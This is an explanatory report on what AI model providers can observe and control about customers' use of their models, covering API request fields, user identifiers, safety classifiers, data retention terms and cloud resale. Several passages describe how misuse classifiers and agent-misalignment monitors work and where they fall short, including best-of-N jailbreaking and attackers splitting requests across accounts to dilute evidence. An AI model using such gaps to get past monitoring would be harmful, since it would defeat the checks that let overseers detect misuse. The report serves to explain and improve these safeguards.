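# What AI model providers can see and control about how customers use their models

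## What lies between a model provider and the place where its model is used?

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. A company that trains one and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a model provider. Customers mostly reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its reply. The model runs in a data centre, while the customer's product and the people who act on its output are elsewhere. A bank or hospital can therefore depend on a model without the provider knowing.

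Several companies may stand between a model provider and the place where its model is used. A cloud host, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, runs or resells another company's model on its own platform. A model router passes requests from many applications to many models. An integrator builds a product on someone else's model, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses the finished product in its own work. The person affected by that work may not know that a model was used. Few sales involve all of these parties. An integrator may buy directly from the provider, and a large bank may build its own tools, which makes it both integrator and deployer.

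Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that makes the other's AI work possible; the recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched public documents month by month from November 2022 and used more than 13,000 documents to draw links between about 9,700 organisations. They warn that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the big providers. Such a map is likely to miss links like a hospital's contract with a small software firm.

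Who handles the data also varies with the sales channel. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor (the party that handles data on a customer's behalf) for its own API and for two cloud offerings, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company is the data processor.

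No single company controls the whole supply chain, so each depends on what the companies next to it pass on. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that, as a result, a downstream developer who must explain a prediction cannot probe an upstream model as it would its own, and has to build its explanation from those that other companies provide. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that users often have little view of upstream processes either. Information about use has to travel the other way, from the deployer up to the provider, and it arrives only if someone at each link chooses to pass it on.

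In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys triage software, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, from an integrator. A nurse types a note at the desk, and the software sends it to a model with a request for a three-line summary that starts with the main complaint. The integrator's code, running on the hospital's computers, then moves the patient up or down the queue based on certain words in the summary. The software never requests an urgency rating from the model, so the calls look to the provider like ordinary text summaries.

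### What one request contains

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's main API, lists 19 parameters for a request. Only three are compulsory: the name of the model, the messages, and a ceiling on the length of the answer. The parts that could tell a provider something about use are these:

| Part of the request | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Which account is calling, and so which customer pays | Which of that customer's products or clients caused the call |
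| Model name | The model, sometimes a snapshot (a fixed, dated version) | Why the customer chose it |
| System prompt (optional) | The integrator's standing instructions on task and manner | Whatever the integrator did not write down |
| Messages | The text to work on, with any earlier turns | Where the text came from and where the answer goes |
| Tool definitions (optional) | Names and descriptions of programs the model may ask for | What those programs do once the customer's computers run them |
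| Output format (optional) | The labels of the fields the answer must fill | How the software uses each field |
| End-user identifier (optional) | That two requests come from the same user | Who the user is |
| Arrival time and token count | When the call came and how much text went in and out | How much depends on the answer |

In the last row, a token is a word or a piece of one. The response includes the number of tokens the request used because customers pay by the token. Any server can record when a request arrives, although the time is not a parameter.

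An API request has no parameter for its purpose, the industry, the deployer's name, or what happened after the previous answer. The customer's software also selects the text that the provider receives. The API doesn't carry the conversation over from one call to the next, so the software resends the earlier turns each time, including the model's own replies, and can shorten them first.

An integrator may still reveal its purpose through a system prompt that mentions an emergency department, a tool named "set_queue_position", or an output format with a field for urgency. The invented integrator isn't trying to hide its purpose, but it uses none of these because its code does the sorting afterwards and the model doesn't need the information.

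### End-user identifiers

An integrator sends all its users' requests under its own account, which makes it hard for a provider to block just one user. OpenAI therefore lets integrators attach a "safety identifier" to every request, a string that stays the same for each end user. It recommends the identifier for products where individual users interact with a model, but does not require it. Integrators have a reason to use it, since OpenAI can then block one user rather than the whole organisation.

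These strings are meant to conceal who the user is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a code that can't easily be reversed. Anthropic tells customers to leave names, email addresses and phone numbers out of its equivalent field. A provider can thus recognize a returning user without learning who they are. Intermediaries can make users harder to tell apart. OpenRouter, a model router, incorporates the identifier into its own hashed identity before sending it to the provider, and if an application supplies no identifier, all its users share one identity. In the hospital, the identifier would stand for the nurse who typed the note, or perhaps for the hospital's login. The patient would have no identifier because they don't use the software.

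Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a beta feature for keeping a fuller record, in which a platform can register its end customers and then name the one a request is for. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can hold the customer's real name, country, entity type and account-opening date. It also distinguishes users of a product from companies to which the platform resells access. All of this is "as the platform states them; not verified by Anthropic", although a platform can send its customer a link to a separate Verification Portal. If the triage integrator registered the hospital, Anthropic would have a name and a country but no set field for what the software does there. The integrator could add that in a free-form space of up to 16 entries.

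### Content, customer, purpose, consequence

Knowing how a customer uses a model could mean knowing the content of the exchange, who the customer is, what purpose the answer serves, or what happens after someone acts on it. A provider can easily know some of these things without knowing the others.

The content of a request may not show where the model is being used. A note about a 60-year-old man with chest pain could come from an emergency department, a medical school, a transcription firm or a researcher who makes up patients to test software. The provider learns who the customer is from the account and the bill, and in the triage case the bill goes to the integrator.

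A provider may know a customer's sector without knowing what the customer uses the model for. Organisations that want to send protected health information to Anthropic's API, for example, sign a business associate agreement, a contract under the US health-privacy law HIPAA. Signing strongly suggests that the customer works in or near health care. But the customer may be using the model to write appointment reminders, check insurance claims or prioritise patients, and may well be doing all three through the same account.

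Even if the integrator also told the provider that its software sorts emergency patients, the provider would not know whether a nurse rereads each note and corrects the order, or whether anyone has waited too long because a summary left out their chest pain. Any such harm would occur after the API call had ended. OpenAI recommends that a human review outputs before use, especially in high-stakes work. In an example close to this one, it says that when an application summarises notes, the human should have easy access to the originals. But a summary request looks the same to the provider whether or not the hospital follows that advice.

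Content can tell a provider something about purpose. Anyone who read a thousand of these notes, arriving at all hours of the night, would probably guess that they came from an emergency department. But a person or program has to look for that pattern, and even then the content may not show what the hospital uses the summaries for. Summaries for its archive and summaries that order its queue could be identical word for word.

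### Real-time classifiers and later review

Providers have safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that score requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. A real-time classifier does this while the model is still answering, so it can stop the answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it produces each token. The probe gives a running score, smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second and costlier classifier, itself a small language model, which scores the answer together with the question. The system then takes a weighted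 sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses if the result is too high. The two-stage design exists to save money. Because a flag from the probe leads only to a closer look, the probe can afford many false alarms.

In a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The previous generation refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs; Anthropic says the new one adds about 1%. For this kind of check, cost is therefore no longer much of a reason to leave any exchange unchecked.

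Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic examples about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those classifiers should let a hospital's summaries through, and their scores would not distinguish a summary for the queue from one for the archive. A provider could very likely train a classifier to detect medical work instead. Cunningham and colleagues mention a system at OpenAI whose first stage only decides whether content relates to biology. A similar filter for medicine would pick out the triage notes, but also students' essays and questions about a rash, because it would still be sorting content by topic.

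When a real-time classifier intervenes, the customer finds out at once. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the answer breaks off and the customer's software receives the stop reason "refusal", with a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. When the model itself declines a request, the refusal arrives as normal text. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If an organisation repeatedly triggers high risk scores, OpenAI sends a warning and can later withdraw access to the model.

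Review of stored logs happens after the model has answered. Staff or software can compare requests across days to find patterns that no single exchange shows. They can also search old logs for things they were not checking for at the time, such as accounts that send notes that read like emergency admissions. They cannot block an answer that has already been sent, and they can review the text only if the provider has kept it. A real-time check does not need stored text, so it can still run under zero data retention, where the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing, with some exceptions.

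Some monitoring comes closer to consequences than a weapons classifier does. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions where the stakes are high, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The review takes place during the task but can lag behind the agent. The system can stop some conversations, but the action may already be complete, and stopping does not undo it. The monitoring covers requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not those made through its Chat Completions API. It would have little to review in the triage software, where the model only writes a summary and the integrator's own code takes the consequential step.

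### The simplest case: a direct sale with logs kept

A provider sees most when it sells API access directly and keeps the logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. OpenAI also holds what it calls system data: account details, billing, usage statistics, support requests and the schemas customers use to set the format of answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company by default does not retain conversation content except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which require 30 days of retention. If its automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years.

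For the triage software under OpenAI's default terms, the provider knows the integrator's name and billing details, which model it calls, and how much traffic it sends each hour. The provider may also hold the nurses' notes and the summaries for a month, along with any classifier scores. If the integrator sends identifiers, the provider can tell one user from another. It may see the hospital's name if a nurse typed it. The provider does not have the integrator's contract with the hospital or the code that turns a summary into a place in the queue, both of which the integrator has. It also has no record of how long patients waited, which the hospital has.

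## What do zero-retention terms hide, and can misuse be detected without keeping the data?

Under its default terms, OpenAI can keep the nurses' notes in the triage example on its servers for a month. A hospital may well object, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer terms under which they store less. They then have to rely mostly on real-time checks to detect misuse.

### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

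OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their text out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and answers from those logs but doesn't change what the platform stores elsewhere. For instance, the Responses API normally saves each response for at least 30 days. Zero data retention (ZDR) also turns off that storage, even when it is enabled in a request. Under either arrangement, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

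OpenAI can withdraw both arrangements for particular models by notifying the customer in writing, and one of two substitutes then applies. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that text. Under Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and allows no human review unless the law requires it.

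Anthropic also grants ZDR by approval, and its account team must enable it separately for each organisation a customer sets up. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, and the two-year retention of flagged sessions still applies.

Anthropic states in its developer documentation that it retains no data by default. This is hard to reconcile with its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the notice of a 30-day retention rule that began in June 2026. Anthropic told customers without zero-retention terms in that notice that nothing would change for them, which suggests it was already storing their text for some period.

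### What "zero" leaves behind

Some features can't work without storage, and ZDR does not cover them. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. ZDR customers can still use these features, but Anthropic treats doing so as opting out of ZDR for that data. If the triage integrator summarised a backlog of old notes as a batch job, Anthropic would keep the notes for 29 days despite the ZDR contract. OpenAI likewise lists files, batches and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for ZDR.

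OpenAI's ZDR terms remove only customer content from the logs, so account information also remains. Anthropic caches schemas, which set an answer's format, for up to 24 hours after their last use. If a schema has a field for urgency, Anthropic may keep that clue to the customer's purpose longer than it keeps the patient's note.

OpenAI makes an exception to every retention arrangement for suspected child abuse images. It scans images and files when a customer submits them. If the scan detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

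If the triage integrator moved to zero data retention (ZDR), its provider would keep the account and traffic records but lose the stored notes and the pattern in them that pointed to an emergency department.

### Misuse that no single request shows

Checking requests one at a time misses some kinds of misuse. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns can also spread their work over many requests. Someone who has stolen a bank's credentials may send requests that look ordinary individually but differ from that bank's usual traffic. Houze, of OpenAI, describes a similar case in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, in which each request looks like ordinary research but the requests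 together point to an attempted cyberattack.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that for every account planning an attack there are 10,000 honest ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that attackers send a certain kind of request 1.3 times as often as honest users do. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it means that each such request is very weak evidence. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.3:

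odds after n requests = prior odds × 1.3ⁿ

After one request, the odds are 1.3 to 10,000, or about 1 to 7,700. A provider that blocked every account at this point would block about 7,700 honest customers for each attacker. After 20 requests the odds are still only about 1 to 53. After 40 they are

1.3⁴⁰ / 10,000 ≈ 36,100 / 10,000 ≈ 3.6

or 3.6 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 78%. A classifier that judges each request separately and then forgets it never gets past the first step.

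Real requests are rarely independent, which weakens the result. A penetration tester, who attacks computer systems with the owner's permission, may send 40 suspicious requests for one innocent reason. If those 40 carried only as much information as ten independent requests, the odds would be about 1 to 725. An attacker can also split the 40 requests evenly across eight accounts. The odds for each account would then be about 1 to 2,700, so the provider has to link the accounts before it can combine the evidence.

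In principle, none of this requires the provider to keep the text. It could keep a running score for each account, update it with every request and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR, so it has some of the material for such a score. But a score computed one request at a time can't capture patterns across requests, such as 300 prompts that are near-copies of each other. Without the text, the provider also can't recalculate the score when it learns of a new kind of attack, and a reviewer has nothing to read when a customer disputes the score.

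Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information. OpenAI also says that it needs some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some information has to be kept, but in the summer of 2026 they disagreed about how much and who should hold it.

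### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

Anthropic acted first, requiring 30 days' retention from 9 June 2026 for what it calls Mythos-class models. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is generally available and has the same underlying model with additional safeguards. Anthropic calls models under this rule Covered Models. The rule applies on every platform, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the retained text stays with the cloud company.

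The rule overrode existing ZDR arrangements for these models. Requests to Fable 5 returned an error if the customer had not turned retention on. Customers could turn it on for a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others, or stay with older models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can access it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

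Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the questions. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It would look for patterns across related requests while the text stayed on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. The company promised to begin the rollout and share a technical white paper in September.

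On 1 September, Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR. For those customers and that period, Anthropic accepted the detection gap that the June rule was meant to close.

By late November, the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic added the 5.2 models on 9 November. The 30-day minimum was still the default for all six. The temporary ZDR option covered the three Fable models, but only for a customer's "own internal business applications". A hospital that built its own triage tool might therefore qualify, but an integrator that sells triage software to hospitals would need separate terms with Anthropic to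 extend the option to them. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

### How the two designs work

Security chiefs at large US banks helped shape Anthropic's design through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an industry group. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Scott DePasquale, who heads the group, says they asked who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. The table compares both designs on similar questions, using the companies' descriptions from August and September.

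| Step | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | On infrastructure the customer controls, or with OpenAI in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer; for text stored with OpenAI, its staff have no copy | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What software reads it | OpenAI's automated systems, across related requests | Anthropic's automated systems, over a rolling window of traffic |
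| What signal leaves | The category and severity of an alert go to OpenAI; the full alert goes to the customer | The flag goes to the customer; Anthropic mentions no separate signal to itself |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer, which may share text with OpenAI | The customer's staff, with no Anthropic reviewer required |
| Who can act | OpenAI can take enforcement action on the signal; the customer can investigate | The customer takes the flag from there; Anthropic describes no enforcement step of its own |

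Anthropic's customers can choose their own storage, their own encryption keys, fully automated review, or any combination of these. If a bank chooses only the storage option, a person at Anthropic may still review its data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data.

The two designs differ in how they handle a dishonest customer. If someone has stolen a bank's credentials, or a bank employee is misusing the model, the bank has good reason to act on a flag. But if the customer itself is the attacker, a flag sent only to the customer goes only to the attacker. Anthropic lowers this risk by checking which organisations are eligible. Its real-time classifiers would probably also keep checking requests, as they do during the temporary ZDR arrangement, but they judge each request separately. OpenAI receives at least a category and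 a severity, which it can use to decide whether to cut the customer off.

OpenAI's arrangement makes false alarms harder to resolve. Its staff would know that a customer had triggered an alert, such as one for a severe cyber threat, but not what the customer had written. A customer that wants to appeal can share the relevant text, but it may have to give up some privacy to do so. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details of how the system would handle false positives. Gogia says that under OpenAI's approach, the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He made the comparison before Anthropic announced its own customer-held version, which narrowed the difference between the two companies.

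Attackers who spread their work across several customer companies are a problem for both designs. If each customer's logs sit in its own account under its own keys, a program has to compare the logs, or at least scores drawn from them, to detect these attackers. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a reason for its system, and Anthropic also wants to correlate activity across accounts. In their announcements, neither company explains whether its software can do this for accounts belonging to different customers.

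### "Our staff cannot see it"

The DeepLearning.AI analysis raises the more basic objection that promising employees can't see the data is different from promising the company's systems can't. To scan text for misuse, software the provider wrote has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is stored. Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you".

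This is also true of ordinary ZDR. A model can't summarise a nurse's note without processing the words, and a real-time classifier has to process them too. The new designs also store a copy, which a program reads again later. That copy can be stolen, or a court can demand it. DeepLearning.AI reports that in 2025 a court in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Neither company has addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the provider.

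One reply is that many customers worry most about access by the provider's staff. A hospital or law firm may have to follow rules about who can read a file, and its own reviewers are already cleared to do so. Such a customer benefits if only its own staff can open the log and the provider receives just a category and a severity. But the customer still has to trust that the provider's program does only what the provider says. A later version could look for other things or send out more.

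Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The data stays encrypted until it enters an isolated part of a processor, and the hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software is running there. A customer can check the attestation before releasing its keys. Anthropic has published a research sketch along these lines, in which data stays encrypted except while it is being processed. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that the same methods can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default.

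With attestation, the provider could promise that only a known program reads the text and that this program can release only a known kind of signal. That would answer much of the objection, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems themselves. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates matter particularly here because attackers change their methods, so the provider will want to change the detector often, and the customer will not yet have checked each new version. Gogia likewise considers the architecture feasible and verification the hard part.

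The objection therefore still applies to the August and September announcements, which include commitments about staff, storage and keys but give outsiders no way to confirm what the monitoring software does. Neither company had published an independent audit when DeepLearning.AI compared the two designs.

### What had shipped by early December

Private Safety Processing has reached some customers. By late November, OpenAI's data terms listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing and required customers using it to set up their own storage. The Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from 28 November, says that the rollout began in September, that only a small group of companies had access, and that OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch.

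The promised white paper very likely exists, since OpenAI's terms refer customers to its Appendix A. It's unclear whether OpenAI has released it to the public or only to customers. The terms include one technical detail missing from the August preview. Under Private Retention, the version in which OpenAI stores the text, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample, which affects detection. If the system kept one in four of the attacker's 40 requests in the earlier calculation, and none had been flagged, it would have ten to analyze and the odds would return to about 1 to 725.

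The terms also qualify OpenAI's August statement that its staff would not get access to customer content even after a flag. Safety Retention allows such access for customers whom OpenAI moves onto it, so the August promise applies to customers under Private Safety Processing, not to everyone who signed up for ZDR.

Anthropic's system is also partly available. Its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, with the goal of making it broadly available in the autumn. The Russian report describes it as a beta open to enterprise customers. Anthropic still offered the temporary ZDR option in late November, which suggests that many customers had not yet switched.

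OpenAI has separately begun to test confidential computing. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company introduced Private Inference on 29 September and began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. Prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI sells Private Inference and Private Safety Processing together as Private Intelligence. Its August preview of Private Safety Processing did not mention attestation.

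### Whether the signals show how critical a workflow is

Both systems look for misuse, and a critical workflow is usually legitimate. Anthropic's software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's signal contains an alert's category and the severity of the suspected misuse. The triage software should trigger neither system, so it could order a hospital's queue for years without producing a signal, just like an office tool that tidies up meeting notes.

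Because the software reads many requests together, the companies could probably adapt it to recognise an emergency department from its notes. Neither company lists this as a purpose. Doing so would require a new kind of signal, which customers who negotiated for narrow signals might not accept. Even that signal would not show how the hospital uses the summaries.

Anthropic learned more about critical uses of its models from discussions while designing the system than it is likely to learn from the system itself. It talked with every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. FIS, a financial technology company, told Anthropic that it runs infrastructure for moving money and would keep the retained data in its own account. A provider can learn from such conversations that a bank or payment company wants the provider's most capable models for sensitive work. It would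 have to ask further to find out which of the customer's processes would stop if the model stopped working.

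## What does a provider learn when a cloud company sells its model?

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells models from many companies through its Bedrock service. A bank that already keeps its systems on AWS can buy Claude there without opening an account with Anthropic. For most Claude models on Bedrock, Anthropic earns money but sees none of the prompts, and it may not know who the customer is.

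AWS runs the models itself, according to company documentation quoted in AWS re:Post's *Amazon Bedrock*, a thread on AWS's question forum. Anthropic delivers a model to AWS, and the Bedrock team copies Anthropic's software into a "Model Deployment Account". AWS has one such account per provider in each region (a group of its data centres), and the provider has no access to it. Customers' requests go to the copy in that account, so the provider can't read the prompts, the answers or the logs.

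### What reaches the provider

Anthropic is the formal seller of its models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. But AWS sends the invoices, under service terms recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic must therefore learn at least how much it is owed.

AWS charges for Claude Fable 5 by the token, so the model's total sales also give a rough estimate of how many tokens customers used. At a hypothetical flat price of $10 per million tokens, $1 million in monthly sales would mean 100 billion tokens, which could come from one bank or ten thousand small firms. Whether AWS breaks the sales figure down by customer for Anthropic presumably depends on their private contract.

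It's less clear how often Anthropic learns a customer's name. Bedrock customers sign up with AWS, and Anthropic's terms take effect no later than a customer's first use of the service, so a company can contract with Anthropic without ever contacting it. Anthropic does learn the names of some customers, such as the small vetted group with access to Claude Mythos 5. Customers who want ZDR for a model that normally requires storage must apply for it. AWS decides these applications "in coordination with the model provider", for one account and one model at a time. In October, AWS's *Data retention* page still sent Claude customers to Anthropic to apply. Anthropic is therefore more likely to learn the name of a bank that asks for stricter privacy than of one that accepts the defaults.

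Anthropic also keeps some control over how the model behaves. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, harmful prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology went instead to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the company's testers later worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards. Anthropic can build such a safeguard without learning which Bedrock customers trigger it.

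### Bedrock's retention modes

A Bedrock customer chooses a retention mode, which sets the most that AWS may do with its text. The late-November edition of AWS's *Data retention* describes four, from strictest to most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | AWS puts no prompts or answers in lasting storage |
| default | The model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep text to check for abuse |
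| aws_review | AWS may keep text and its staff may read it |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | AWS may also share text with the model provider, though it does not currently do so |

A customer can set the mode for a whole account in one region or for a single project. A project's setting overrides the account's, and if neither is set, the model's default applies. Each model has an "allowed_modes" list of every mode permissive enough for it. AWS blocks a request if the customer's mode isn't on the list.

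If the triage integrator buys through Bedrock and has set its account to "none", its requests to Claude Fable 5.2 fail with an error, because that model allows only "aws_review" and "provider_data_share". The integrator can create a separate project set to "aws_review" for Fable and leave its other work at "none". This works only on the newer of Bedrock's two connection points, because on the older one the setting covers the whole account in that region. A large company can also restrict its developers to "none", in which case they can't use Fable unless AWS has approved the account for ZDR.

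The mode limits how much text AWS can keep, but AWS may keep less. Opus 4.8 allows all four modes, including "none", so AWS keeps no text from its use even if the account is set to "aws_review". For a model like this, neither AWS nor Anthropic has stored prompts to examine later.

AWS treats Fable 5 and 5.1 differently. It keeps all traffic to these models for up to 30 days and searches it for abuse with software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. Anthropic requires this human review as a condition of access to the models, but AWS carries it out and does not share the text. AWS's description of the process does not mention reporting the reviewers' findings to Anthropic.

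### The reversal of 2026

The arrangement was different when Fable 5 launched on Bedrock on 9 June 2026, because the model then accepted only "provider_data_share". According to the June edition of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS would share prompts and answers with Anthropic under the 30-day rule. AWS warned in its launch post that once a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The same day, it added a clause to its service terms under which customers consented to having their content and metadata transferred to Anthropic.

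Many customers had chosen Bedrock because model providers couldn't see their data. Chris Farris argued in a critique for Securosis, a security research firm, that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a customer with health data that had signed a business associate agreement with AWS but did not know whether it could get one with Anthropic through Bedrock. The customer said it could not legally share patient data without one. The triage integrator would have had the same problem.

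AWS and Anthropic also gave different accounts of where the text went. Anthropic told customers that text retained from Bedrock stayed in AWS, which seems to conflict with AWS's warning. Farris suggested that both could be right if the text stayed in AWS storage and Anthropic's software and reviewers read it there. He added that neither company had answered the question clearly in writing.

The sharing requirement lasted less than three months. Anthropic had AWS withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June and it returned later, so customers could not use it for part of that time. The AWS re:Post answer, from around late July, still lists "provider_data_share" as required for Fable 5, and AWS's service terms of 20 August still contained the transfer clause. The 1 September version dropped the clause, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas. AWS launched Fable 5.1 the same day under the "aws_review" mode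 and wrote in the launch post that the model did not require sharing data with its provider.

By November the change covered every model on Bedrock. AWS said it "does not share your content with model providers today", even for customers who had left their accounts in the old mode. That statement doesn't cover the period between June and August, and AWS's documents don't show how much text, if any, reached Anthropic then. They also give no reason for the change. Customer objections probably contributed, since Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its customer-held log system, on the same day.

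On Bedrock, customers eligible for that system can use a temporary ZDR option through 31 December 2026. AWS says it will then go back to keeping all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Until then, a bank with this exemption can run one of Anthropic's most capable models without either company keeping its prompts.

### How other platforms differ

A provider can have a month of customers' prompts from one platform and none from another, even when both sell the same model. The table shows who handles any text that a platform retains.

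| Platform | Who stores the text | Who reviews it | Who can suspend a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, all traffic | AWS software, and AWS staff if a classifier flags it | AWS; Anthropic's terms give it the right too |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | AWS software | AWS |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Google | Anthropic's notice names no reviewer | Probably Google |
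| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic, as data processor | Probably Anthropic | Probably both companies |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, which runs the service |

For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. AWS thus keeps less than OpenAI keeps by default when it sells its models directly. As a result, AWS would have trouble detecting the attacker who sends 40 requests that each look harmless, because none of them would be stored.

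Anthropic is a data processor on Microsoft Foundry, which gives it a larger role than it has on Bedrock. Customers set retention for each Azure subscription (a billing and access unit on Microsoft's cloud), so a company with ZDR needs a separate subscription for the models that require storage. By contrast, until at least 2025 Microsoft ran OpenAI's models itself on Azure and told customers that OpenAI could not see their prompts.

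AWS also sells Claude in two ways, on Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, and offers Fable 5.1 through both (AWS, 2026). AI Radar, a site that summarises AWS announcements, describes Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic's own API and console with AWS billing and sign-in. There, Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as in a direct sale. Anthropic could therefore hold a month of prompts from one hospital that uses Claude "on AWS" and none from another.

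### How usage policies reach resold customers

A customer who uses a Claude model on Bedrock deals with AWS but still accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, which include its usage policy. Those terms limit what the customer and its users may do, and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and where a human should review them.

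Unlike Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba has no such contract with Bedrock customers, because AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models. The additional terms for those models consist of links to their published licences.

In the triage example, the integrator is Anthropic's customer and the hospital is one of the integrator's users. Anthropic has no contract with the hospital. If the hospital broke the usage policy and someone sued Anthropic as a result, the integrator would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. That gives the integrator a reason to put similar rules in its own contract with the hospital, but Anthropic would not see that contract unless it asked.

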